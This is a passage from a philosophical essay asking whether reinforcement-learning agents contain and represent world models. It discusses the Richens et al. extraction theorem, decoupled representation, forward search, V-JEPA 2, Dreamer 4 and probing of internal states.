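P-learning needs an agent's Q-values, but in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that behaviour is enough if the agent is sufficiently capable. They assume a fully observable environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and for every goal the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

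The proof extracts a model by giving the agent either-or goals, which work like bets. To apply it to the six rooms, we have to add a way back to S from the line. Say the left door leads to L with an unknown probability p, and otherwise to R. The agent has to go through this door ten times after making its first move, and it can succeed in two ways:

- it makes one particular first move, and then the door leads to L at most r times out of ten;
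- it makes a different first move, and then the door leads to L more than r times.

The first move shows which outcome the agent is betting on. If p is 0.7, an optimal agent bets on "more than r" when r is 6 or less, and on "at most r" when r is 7 or more. Someone who tries every r and sees the switch at 7 can conclude that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Longer sequences narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but the limit on its failures also limits how far off that point can be.

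In general, the error in an extracted probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.07. It is similar for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) but can pursue sequences of 1,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning a model of its environment, whether or not engineers gave it one. But the bound is weak for rare events. An error of 0.07 is small for a probability of 0.7 but far too large for a probability of 0.001, so an imperfect agent may have learned almost nothing about unlikely transitions.

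Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its very next action must achieve, its policy implies no bounds on any transition probability. Someone who only ever has to get from S to L in one move needs to know which door is more likely to lead there, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee that a model extracted from it would be accurate. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and their errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

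Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and agents that see only part of the environment's state. But the theorem still requires competence at every goal, which is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some long goal at which it fails more often than that.

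They therefore assess each transition separately, using only goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition. An agent that does well on these goals must have the transition approximately right, even if it fails elsewhere. For transitions that don't pass the test, a model fitted to the agent's behaviour can differ substantially from the real environment. The test compares the extracted estimate with the true probability, so it is more useful to an engineer who already knows the environment than to one who hopes to learn about it from the agent.

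An optimal policy for just one goal already carries some information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much, assuming that we start out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities. For an environment with n states and m actions, it is exactly

n log₂ m bits

With seven rooms and two actions, this comes to 7 bits, the same number needed to write down the policy as one binary choice per room. So every bit of an optimal policy is information about the environment. But 7 bits is very little compared with the 39 it can take to specify where each of the 14 moves leads, even if nothing happens by chance.

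If this is enough to count as having a model, the standard is very low. Richens and colleagues make a related complaint about the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as showing that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Under the theorem, a deterministic policy would count as a model even if it chose the same action in every state. "Always move towards G" is a policy of this kind.

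### Whether the agent represents the model

Both kinds of extraction need someone outside the agent, who in P-learning knows the reward functions and solves the equations, and in the other method chooses the bets and does the statistics. The results show that an agent's values or behaviour can determine a model of its environment, but they don't by themselves show that the agent represents the environment as the model describes it.

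Most of this work is careful about that step. Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they can't draw conclusions about what the agent knows. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a model takes inside an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem about agents that adapt to changes in their environment leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally.

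Letcher and colleagues suggest that we can view a model that fits an agent's Q-values as a possible "subjective belief" of the agent. Some philosophers, most famously Daniel Dennett, hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief makes sense of, so nobody has to find the belief inside the agent. A common worry about this view is that many different sets of beliefs make sense of the same behaviour. Training on enough goals can reduce them to one.

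The extracted model can also be false, as a belief can. Suppose someone swaps the doors after training. When the goal is H, the agent still takes the right door. It arrives in L and needs six moves to reach H instead of two. The model extracted from its Q-values still places R behind the right door, and this error explains the detour.

The Richens theorem doesn't allow for large errors of this kind, because it applies only to competent agents, whose extracted models are close to the truth. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent instead performs nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to find out.

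These results support the view that action role fixes content. If a policy for many goals determines the transition probabilities, then the models extracted from two agents that would act alike for every goal must be nearly the same. Such a model describes the world in detail, yet it contains nothing beyond what the agent is disposed to do. X's role in guiding action seemed too coarse to give it a content such as "in R" because we had considered only one goal.

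The most serious problem with treating the extracted model as a belief is that almost any numbers can produce a unique model. Letcher and colleagues prove that when there are as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has exactly one solution, however the values arose. We could therefore extract a "model" from a table of random numbers. Sometimes it would contain negative probabilities, but sometimes it might look like a possible environment, even though the table has no beliefs. Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection to older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, that derive beliefs from consistent choices. One might be able to fit a model and a set of preferences to an agent that acts at random. A defender of the belief interpretation could answer that the agent must also be good at reaching its goals. That excludes the random table, but it makes the belief depend on the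 agent's success as well as on the fit between the model and its Q-values.

A different objection is that an outsider might be able to recover a model from an agent that can't use it as one. A driver might have a table of the driving times from every street corner in a town to ten landmarks. To reach a landmark, the driver checks the times from the neighbouring corners and goes to the corner with the shortest. A patient mathematician could probably reconstruct the street map from the table. But the driver can't use the table to get to an address that isn't one of the landmarks, and it would be odd to say they have been consulting a map.

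The Reacher agents are in the same position as the driver. Letcher and colleagues describe the success on new goals as a "hidden" ability of these agents, but the agents never reached a target speed themselves. The researchers extracted the models, wrote new rewards and trained new policies. The success of those policies is good evidence that the agents' Q-values contained information about the arm's movements, but not that the agents could use it for anything except the four original goals.

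How an agent produces its values matters for theories that require an internal vehicle. One agent might look them up in a table while another computes them by searching a world model. If their Q-values are the same, P-learning extracts the same model from both. The searching agent has a state for what lies behind the left door, and its search uses that state. The table agent has one number for the left door when the goal is G and another when the goal is H. Both numbers are needed to identify L, but the agent never uses them together because it pursues one goal at a time. So on Shea's or Gładziejewski's theory, no state of the table agent is a good candidate for representing where the door leads. Rosenberg and Anderson's definition also starts from a token that guides action, so even a guidance theorist may hesitate to attribute this content to the table.

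Training depended on where the door led, but the environment supplied the next room each time, so the agent did not need to store which room came next.

Richens and colleagues argue that the model must nevertheless be inside the agent, because the policy is a function of the network's activity and so the activity must encode whatever the policy determines. This is right if "encode" only means that the information is present. But the activity at any moment concerns one situation and one goal, and an outsider has to combine the agent's responses to many goals to get a single probability. If anything in the agent carries the model, it is presumably the network's weights as a whole.

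An agent with a table of Q-values can't work out the position of a door as soon as it matters and then use it for any purpose, as people can with their tacit beliefs. Most people, for example, tacitly believe that Paris has more than eleven inhabitants, though they have never thought about it and probably have no separate memory of it.

To see the difference, suppose the agent has a third goal, in L, and a separate table for each goal. The left door leads to L, so its Q-values for the goals in G, H and L are 0.729, 0.531 and 0.9. Now someone swaps the doors, and the agent practises only with the goal in H. The left door's Q-value for H rises to 0.81, because the door now leads to R, but its Q-value for L is still 0.9. The agent acts as though the door leads to R when the goal is H and as though it leads to L when the goal is L. No room fits all three Q-values. The closest match, by the measure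 that Letcher and colleagues use for deterministic environments, is S, so the extracted model has the door leading back to the room it starts from, a belief that doesn't explain anything the agent does.

An agent with a planner would correct a single entry and act accordingly for all three goals. A network that shares its weights across goals might or might not change its behaviour for all three. If practising with one goal also corrected the agent's choice of door for the others, this would be some evidence that the network has a state for where the door leads. Researchers can look for such a state more directly with probes and interventions. Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions risks circularity, because expecting an agent to adapt its behaviour sensibly to a changed internal state already assumes that it has a causal model. But an intervention can fail to have the predicted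 effect, so when one succeeds, researchers learn something about the agent that they didn't have to assume.

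## States that operate apart from current perception and action

A planning agent in S may consider the left door and decide against it. To do that, it computes a state for room L, though it isn't in L and isn't going there. Cases like this suggest a quick argument against action-based theories: if a state can operate while the agent does nothing about its object, it can't get its content from guiding action. But "apart from action" can mean three different things:

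- A *general-purpose* state is available to many behaviours and tied to none, like a person's knowledge of where the kitchen is.
- An *off-line* state is active without its object and without any movement, as when someone pictures the walk to the kitchen.
- A *pretrained* state is one that a system learns before it takes any action, as when a network learns from video and later controls a robot.

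A state can be general-purpose without ever being off-line. For example, a monkey's internal state for eagles may occur only when an eagle is in view, yet help guide several responses. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson similarly distinguishes decoupled representations from what Peter Gärdenfors calls detached ones, which stand for things that are not present and did not recently trigger the state.

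### From detection to decoupled representation

The best-known account of general-purpose states is the philosopher Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), which describes how belief-like states could have evolved from simpler ones. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out the steps, starting with a detection system, in which one cue triggers one response. For example, a cockroach runs when hairs on two appendages at the end of its abdomen register a gust of air. Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind* gives the example of ants that carry dead nestmates out when they detect oleic acid, which decaying corpses produce.

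Detection systems need few resources and work well where cues are reliable, but they fail when other animals exploit them. Some fireflies find mates by approaching a certain pattern of flashes, and predators lure them by producing the same pattern. Sterelny describes two improvements. Robust tracking uses several cues for the same thing, as when a reed warbler checks an egg's size, colour and shape, and takes into account whether it has seen a cuckoo near the nest. Response breadth allows several responses to the same thing, so an animal that has registered a predator may flee, approach or stay alert. Together, these improvements produce what Sterelny calls decoupled representation, a state that tracks something in the world but doesn't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour.

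In the original six rooms, X is close to a detection system, because the sign triggers X and X triggers a move. Adding an echo as a second cue would make the tracking more robust. The button gives X some response breadth, because the agent presses the button when it is lit and walks when it isn't.

Breadth of response is a poor measure of decoupling, though. The blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) points out that an animal might choose among many responses using a separate, specialised cue for each, while another might draw on long-term memory and general knowledge to choose between only two. Agents in the six rooms never have more than a few actions to choose from, however much they know about the line.

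Papineau (2004) raises a related problem in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, a review of Sterelny's book. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert. But it may have separate states for eagles that are close, at a middle distance and far away, each with its own fixed response. Sterelny can answer that the representation of the eagle as such is still not tied to one response. The same doubt arises about X, since "X with the button lit" and "X with the button unlit" each lead to a single behaviour.

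Papineau suggests a different test, on which a state is decoupled if it leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states. A motivational state is one whose function is to bring about a definite effect, such as getting food or warmth. An animal that sees a fruit tree may lie in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry. The state produced by seeing the tree has no such function, and it guides behavior under whichever motivation is active. Frogs seem to fail this test, because they use different visual information to catch prey and to avoid obstacles, and damage to the visual system can remove one ability without the other.

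Learning doesn't guarantee decoupling either. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If it has only linked the bell to pressing, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has also registered that pressing brings food, it will press only when it wants food, and when thirsty it could learn to pull a chain for water at the same bell. Papineau thinks rats can learn in the second way. If so, decoupled states are much older and more common than Sterelny suspected. He conjectured that they might have appeared only in great apes, which needed to keep track of one another's minds.

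A Q-learner with a single goal resembles the rat that has only linked the bell to pressing. The agent with one goal in G and another in H seems more likely to meet Papineau's test, because in R it moves towards G or away from it depending on the goal signal. But its behaviour doesn't show whether it meets the test. It does if the network has one state for R that combines with a separate state for the goal. The network may instead have one state for "in R with the goal in G" and another for "in R with the goal in H", each with its own fixed move, which raises the same problem as the eagle. Even a network whose state for R is the same whatever the goal can be model-free, because it may contain no information about where the doors lead.

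Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that Sterelny's definition fails to capture belief-like states, and that decoupled representation, properly understood, occurs in almost all multicellular animals. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's account and thinks it needs no major revision, but accepts that it contains little about the steps between simple and complex control, and that the line between input and output is often less clear than Sterelny suggests. Christensen's conclusion is plausible for artificial networks. In a small network whose hidden units each feed several outputs, a hidden state can affect many behaviours without having the function of controlling any one of them, though few people would call that state a belief.

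Some philosophers nevertheless treat decoupling as a condition for representing anything at all. Ganson argues against a version that requires a state to contribute to behaviour independently of any specific stimulus, which would rule out the states behind reflexes. His counterexample is a predator with an inborn aversion to brightly coloured, poisonous frogs. If harmless mimics become more common, the predator's visual state has the same causes and effects as before, but avoidance is less often the right response. The information the state carries therefore helps to explain why the behaviour succeeds, as does the state's causal role. The same would apply to X if we put the reward in a random room in every episode. X would still send the agent towards G, but going there would lead to the reward less often.

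Ganson's test shows that information can matter in an inflexible system. But by this test a smoke alarm probably also represents fire, since its success depends on how often smoke comes from a fire. The test therefore won't persuade anyone who wanted to exclude such devices. Decoupling is more convincing as a condition on what kind of content a state has. If an agent uses a state for many goals, and each goal calls for a different response, there is little reason to say that the state carries an instruction.

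### Running a model without moving

Spurrett describes means-end reasoning as the capacity to simulate transitions between states of the world and to evaluate them with the same sensitivity to reward that the animal uses in real experience. The philosopher Rick Grush proposed a mechanism for the simulation, which he called an emulator. It is a forward model of the body that normally helps control movement when sensory feedback is late or noisy.

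In normal use, an emulator works as follows:

1. The controller sends a command to the arm and a copy of the command to the emulator.
2. The emulator combines the copy with its last estimate of the arm's position, and predicts the new position and the signal that the senses should deliver.
3. When the real signal arrives, the system compares it with the prediction and shifts the estimate part of the way towards it.

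In symbols, with f for the emulator's model of the arm and h for the signal it expects from a given position,

prediction: x⁻ₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

correction: xₜ = x⁻ₜ + K( yₜ − h(x⁻ₜ) )

Here a is the command, y is the real signal, and K determines how much weight the system gives to the senses. Suppose a robot's hand is at 20 cm on its rail and gets a command to move 5 cm. The emulator predicts 25 cm. If the camera reads 27 cm and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 26 cm.

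In Grush's explanation of motor imagery, the system imagines a movement by stopping the command from reaching the arm and setting K to 0, so that the senses don't affect the estimate. The estimate then goes from 20 to 25, and a second imagined command takes it to 30, while the hand stays at 20. Grush also thought that emulators are representations in a strict sense, because the system can use them in place of the body.

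The imagined estimate of 30 cm is an off-line state, but it is compatible with a theory that ties content to the history of action. The system uses the same function f in imagination and in control, and f matches the arm because the system used and corrected it during real movements. A defender of the theory can say that the estimate means "hand at 30 cm" in imagination because it means that in control.

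Forward search links many such predictions together and uses them to choose. Take the agent with a goal in H, standing in S, with the same reward and discount factor as before:

1. It reads the sign and computes a latent state for S.
2. For each door, its model predicts the next state, which is L for the left door and R for the right.
3. From each predicted state, it considers the available moves and predicts again. From R, a move away from G leads to H, where a further action earns the reward.
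4. It discounts the reward back to the start. The right door gets 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward comes with the third action. The left door gets 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, because the reward comes with the seventh.
5. It goes through the right door, observes the new room and searches again from there.

If the search stops after three actions, the left branch reaches only G. The agent then needs a value estimate for G, which is 0.729, and gets the same answer for the left door, 0.9³ × 0.729 ≈ 0.53.

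The state for L affects this choice by counting against the left door, even though the agent never enters L. If an engineer changed the predicted state from L to H, the left door would be worth 0.9, and the agent would take it. So an off-line state can have a role in action, but we can't infer its content from the movement that follows it.

In the search, the state for L means something like "this is where the left door would lead", rather than "I am here" or "go here", the two contents that Shea suggested for a place cell. If the agent uses the same vehicle when it is really in L, the vehicle's connection with L is the same in both cases, so the difference in content must come from how the search uses it.

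### What makes something a model

Gładziejewski and others hold that models are structural representations, distinguished from other representations by their format. Butlin argues against this in *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022). He adopts an alternative view from recent work in artificial intelligence, that a representation is a model because of what it represents.

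The six-room example shows why the alternative is attractive. One agent might store the line of rooms as a row of units in which neighbouring units stand for neighbouring rooms. Another might store a list with entries such as "from R, away from G: H". A planner can search either one and get the same answers about every action, although only the row looks like a map. In model-based reinforcement learning, both are models of the environment because both specify which state follows from which action.

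A defender of the format view could reply that the list is also structural, since an entry links R to H exactly when a move links them in the world. But the same is true of almost any accurate record, and structural correspondences are easy to find, as Artiga's cricket example showed. A representation can also have structure without being a model in the engineer's sense. A row of units that encoded how bright each room is, in order, would match the rooms in structure but be useless for finding out where a move leads.

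If a world model has content, that content is tied to the agent's possible actions. Each entry in a transition model is a conditional that specifies what would follow if the agent made a certain move. The entry can be true even if the agent neither makes the move nor wants to, but it is still about an action. A world model can therefore be independent of every particular policy and goal, but not of action altogether, because what the agent can do determines which conditionals the model contains.

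### Learning from video before acting

Pretrained states are a harder test of the link between internal states and action, because a network can learn them without commands, goals or rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Pre-Training from Videos* (2022) removed the action input from the kind of latent dynamics model that Dreamer uses and trained the model to reconstruct and predict video. Two systems from 2025 applied action-free pretraining on a larger scale.

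Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a system from the technology company Meta that learned from more than a million hours of internet video, together with a million still images. During training, the researchers hide parts of a clip and the network predicts what is missing. It predicts learned features of the missing parts rather than pixels:

loss = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y) ‖₁

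x is the clip with parts missing and y is the whole clip. E is the encoder, the network that computes latent states, and P is the predictor. Δ marks the positions of the missing parts, and the loss covers only those. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly, and training treats its output as a fixed target. This helps to prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives the same output for every clip. Because the target is a set of features, the network can ignore what nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, and concentrate on things like the path of a moving object.

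To find out what the encoder had learned, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained small classifiers on its output. The system recognised movements in short clips with 77.3% accuracy. On a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7 on a measure that counts a prediction as correct if the right action is among the top five guesses. This was a 44% relative improvement over the previous best model.

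The system learned about actions only after this stage. With the encoder still frozen, the researchers trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. This was under one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The new predictor takes the current latent state and an action, and predicts the latent state of the next frame. To use the model, the researchers gave a robot arm a picture of the desired result, and a planner searched for actions that the model predicted would bring the scene closer to it. Arms in two laboratories picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, although the model had received no data from those laboratories, no reward and no training for the particular tasks.

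The other system, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft. Its predecessor DreamerV3 had depended mostly on a training signal unrelated to reward, which, as Hafner and colleagues noted, might make it possible to pretrain later versions on unlabelled data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train the new agent in three phases:

1. One network learns to compress video frames into latent states, and a second learns to predict the next latent states. The second network takes recorded actions as an input where they exist. For video without them, it gets a learned placeholder.
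2. The second network also learns to predict, for a given task, the actions and rewards in the recorded data.
3. The researchers freeze this network, and the policy improves by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model imagines.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. Obtaining them takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, and it used a hundredth of the data. Hafner and colleagues also found that the world model needs only a small amount of video with recorded actions to learn what actions do, and can get most of its knowledge from video without recorded actions.

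One detail of the design bears directly on Papineau's test: in the second phase, information can pass from the parts of the network that model the game to the parts that receive the task, but not back. If the six-room agent's model had access to the goal G, it might learn that agents with this goal end up in G, and predict G even after a move in the wrong direction. With the one-way connection, the task can influence predictions only through the actions that the agent chooses. Dreamer 4 therefore has a built-in separation between a state for the world and a state for the goal, which we could only guess at in the two-goal agent. The separation isn't complete, because the second phase trains the shared network on rewards and recorded actions as well as on video.

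A few recorded actions can be enough because a network can learn which rooms follow which from video alone. Suppose it watches videos of agents wandering along the line of rooms, with no record of which moves they chose. It can learn that B or H follows R, and that L never does, but not which move leads to which room. If moves towards G look different on the screen from moves away, the network can use a few labelled examples from one room to sort the changes in all the others. *OnlyAct* (2026) learns representations of the actions themselves from unlabelled video. Its training treats clips with the same motion in different scenes as alike, and different clips from the same video as unlike. World models that used these representations transferred actions to new domains better than those that used earlier methods of this kind.

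Learning by watching has limits that labels can't remove. If the videos show only agents on their way to G, B always follows R, and the network has no evidence that H is next door. V-JEPA 2's training videos also included many clips of human actions and tutorials on household tasks, so the network learned from the results of people's actions before it took any of its own.

By Butlin's standard, V-JEPA 2's encoder isn't a model of the environment in the engineer's sense until the second stage, because before then nothing in it specifies what follows from the robot's actions. Yet it is hard to believe that its states had no content before that stage. On a theory like Millikan's, they could already have some, because the predictor can count as their consumer even though it never moves anything, like the part of Dreamer that reconstructs images.

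It is less clear what those states would be about. The predictor succeeds when its output matches the features that the copy of the encoder computes. On a strict reading of Shea's theory, matching these features is the task, and the states may represent nothing beyond them. The cup in the video would be relevant only because the features correlate with it. Once the robot uses the same states to move cups, the correlation with cups explains its success directly, so the states would come to represent cups. It seems wrong for their content to change so much at this point, since the encoder's weights don't change. One could avoid this by saying that the predictor's task was always to fill in the missing part of the *scene*, but the loss doesn't determine whether that was the task.

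### Whether planning counts as action

General-purpose states do not refute action-based theories. A state for R may lead to one move when the goal is in G and the opposite move when the goal is in H. No single behaviour then fixes the state's content, but a defender of these theories can identify its action role with the whole pattern of behaviour across goals.

The usual reply about off-line states is that planning is itself something the agent does, and the guidance theory's notion of action is broad enough to include it.

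This reply is informative as long as the defender can describe an internal process that would not count. Rosenberg and Anderson count only processes that things like attention and valuation can modify. A search like MuZero's plausibly qualifies, because values and priors determine which branches the agent explores. A fixed routine that always predicts the same number of steps for every action is a doubtful case, and V-JEPA 2's predictor does not qualify when it fills in gaps during pretraining. The theory could therefore be wrong, since it implies that a state used in a flexible search has a basis for content that an otherwise similar state in a fixed computation lacks. Someone who thinks both states are about the room behind the left door would disagree with the theory.

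The reply becomes trivial if every internal update counts as an action. Any state that affects a later state would then guide action, and the theory would require only that a state with content has some effect inside the system. Its opponents can accept this requirement too, and one of them, Gładziejewski, never claimed that a map could represent a city without affecting anything.

Even the informative version can be circular. We naturally describe the agent's mental action as comparing the route through L with the route through R. But if the process is a comparison of those routes because its states represent L and R, we can't also use the comparison to explain what the states represent. The defender needs to describe the process without using the contents. One way is to follow it to the movement at the end and say that the search is about the rooms behind the doors because its result determines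 which door the agent goes through. That works for a planner connected to a body, but not for one that engineers have permanently disconnected, unless the defender appeals to what the planner used to do, as Millikan would.

Pretrained states need a different reply, since the encoder guides no action before the robot is introduced. A defender can say that these states have content because an agent could later use them to act, but the strength of that reply depends on which uses count. The claim that an arm can use the states after 62 hours of training, with the encoder frozen, is substantial, and Assran and colleagues could have found it to be false. If the defender claims only that some possible system could use them, the reply is close to empty, because almost any state that carries information can guide something if the system using it is elaborate enough.

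The substantial version is also hard to combine with the guidance theory as Rosenberg and Anderson wrote it, which requires an agent that standardly uses the token. Suppose there were two identical copies of the encoder, and engineers deleted one and connected the other to an arm. If actual future use fixes content, only the second copy's states ever had any, though no test beforehand could have told the two apart. If the capacity to be used is enough, both copies had content, but the information and structure they got from video gave them that capacity, so the defender's account of what the states represent is very close to a rival theory's. A defender can still consistently deny that the encoder represented anything before the robot used it, but this means giving up a very natural explanation of why so little robot data was enough, which is that the encoder already represented objects and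 how they move.

### Acting for reasons and unity of purpose

If off-line states can have content, they may also affect what kind of agent a system is. Butlin had argued that reinforcement learners can be agents in a minimal sense because they learn from the results of their outputs. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems that use a model of the environment for forward search are capable of a form of agency we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

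An agent that chooses by searching plausibly acts for a reason. A trained Q-learner goes through the right door out of habit, because doing so had good results in the past. The searching agent goes through it partly because of a consideration that is active in the agent at the time, namely that the right door leads to R and H is next to R. If that consideration changes, so does the choice, without any new reward. Acting for a reason in this sense doesn't require the agent to state its reasons or reflect on them.

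*V-JEPA 2* and Dreamer 4 each have one of these features. The robot arm with V-JEPA 2 searches a model before it moves, but the system never learned from rewards or from the results of its own choices. Dreamer 4 did learn from consequences, though only imagined ones, and its trained policy chooses actions without a search. If learning from consequences is necessary for agency, the robot arm has the machinery for acting on reasons without being an agent. One could avoid this awkward result by saying that forward search can also make a system an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes a view of this sort, on which the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. The robot arm then easily qualifies as an agent, but a model-free Q-learner, which Butlin counts as a minimal agent, apparently doesn't.

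Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that such accounts leave out the coherence that agency requires. On Dennett's view of belief, any agent must be fairly coherent, because only coherent behaviour supports attributing beliefs and goals to it. A realist instead identifies representations with particular internal states. Each state gets its content separately, so the states can conflict, much as the agent's separate tables for each goal did after someone swapped the doors.

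Goals can also conflict. Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep their friends' good opinion. To avoid undermining themselves, they have to weigh the two goals in a reasonably stable way. Suppose that in the six rooms, rewards are available in both G and H, but the agent's weighting of the two goals keeps changing. In B, it gives more weight to H and moves to R, where it gives more weight to G and moves back to B. Each time, its model is accurate and its search finds the best move for its current priorities, but it may never reach either reward.

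Shea therefore treats mechanisms for coherence as a separate dimension of agency, alongside the sophistication of a system's goals and planning. He thinks the need for them grows as planning becomes more complex, because additional ways of choosing give a system more ways to work against itself. Engineers who want to build agents will have to provide these mechanisms through design or training. Dreamer 4 largely avoids the problem because it receives its task as an input and doesn't have to weigh tasks against each other. An agent that set its own tasks would have to weigh them, even if it had a more accurate world model.

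## Information an agent carries but does not act on

When an agent plans, the state it predicts for a room can affect its choice even if it never enters that room. Other internal states may not affect what the agent does. Suppose an agent's only reward is in G, and its latent state in each room of the line consists of two numbers. The first is its distance from the reward, which is 2 in both L and R. The second is −1 to the left of G and 1 to the right. The rest of the network uses only the first number to select moves and estimate values. An observer could tell from the second number which side of G the agent is on, but the agent would act the same way without it.

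### What a probe can show

Researchers look for such information with probes. They run the agent without changing its weights, and record its internal activity g together with the feature they are interested in. They then fit a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k, so that the right answer usually gets the highest score:

score for k = wₖ · g

In the six rooms, the weights (0, 1) for "right of G" and (0, −1) for "left of G" always give the correct answer.

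A successful probe shows that a simple readout can find the information in the agent's internal activity. It doesn't show that any part of the agent reads that information. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader" and treats control of behaviour as a separate, causal question. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a classifier's internal state can reveal a feature even when its output stays the same whatever value the feature takes.

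The information may also have already been in the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a network's state can't contain more information about a feature than its input did. A successful probe may therefore show only that the network hasn't discarded that information. To find out what training added, researchers fit the same kind of probe to the raw input or to an untrained network and compare the results.

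A high score also does not mean that the agent uses the information well. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that damage to a policy can make an agent's behaviour easier to predict from its internal state, because the agent then fails in the same way every time.

Information can even reach the last step before an action without affecting the action. This example adapts a counterexample from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) to the six rooms. Suppose the agent chooses the move with the higher score. Moving towards G always scores 0, and moving away scores −2 in L and −1 in R. The agent always moves towards G, but the score for moving away reveals which room it is in. So a state may correlate with a feature without affecting anything, or it may affect the network's calculations without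 changing what the agent does. Neither a correlation nor an effect on the calculations is enough to show that the agent acts on the information.

### Criteria for a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build these distinctions into a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A network's internal states contain a world model, in their sense, if a simple readout of those states matches a simple description of the world:

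φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the world, α turns it into an observation, f₁ is the part of the network that computes the internal state, g is now the readout, and φ is the description, such as "which side of G the agent is on". The readout is usually linear, and the description has to be one that people can interpret. Without such limits, one could choose a readout that does all the computation itself, and every network would count as containing a world model.

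They add four terms for the properties that make a world model interesting:

- It is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it off the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it off the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies.
- It is *local* if it works only in some situations.

Whether the agent's second number is part of a learned model depends on how the agent receives the sign. Suppose it gets six numbers, one for each letter, with a 1 for the letter in view and 0 for the rest. A linear function of this input can give any fact about the room, including which side of G it is on and how far it is from G, so none of these facts count as learned. They might count if the agent had to work from a camera image. The side of G counts as emergent, because the agent's move and value are the same in L and R, but it isn't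 causal. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the same possibility in general terms, as a state with one part that contains a world model and another that supplies everything the output depends on.

One example of a causal model is a single neuron in a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The network produced negative text when researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

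The definition is less demanding than what engineers mean by a world model in model-based reinforcement learning, because it requires a representation of the current state of the world but not of what an action would lead to. But it is stricter in that good performance is not enough. A lookup table that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly doesn't contain a model of the game. Similarly, a model that researchers extract from an agent's Q-values doesn't qualify unless they can also find it in the agent's internal states.

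### Maps in agents that cannot see

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated houses. At each step, the agents received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, but they couldn't see walls or feel collisions. They could move forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop. Their network had a general-purpose memory with no built-in layout for a map. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Agents without memory almost never reached it, and performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps.

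To look for maps, the researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the drawings came from the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. This result is a correlation, and some of the plan came from what the drawing network had learned about houses. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

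Wijmans and colleagues also copied the first agent's final memory into a second blind agent, trained to start with such memories, and gave it the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts that left out the first agent's detours. It scored 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%, on a measure where 100% means always succeeding by the shortest path. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained agent, which scored about 13 percentage points lower than the one with the trained memory. The trained memory helped just as much on the journey from the goal back to the start.

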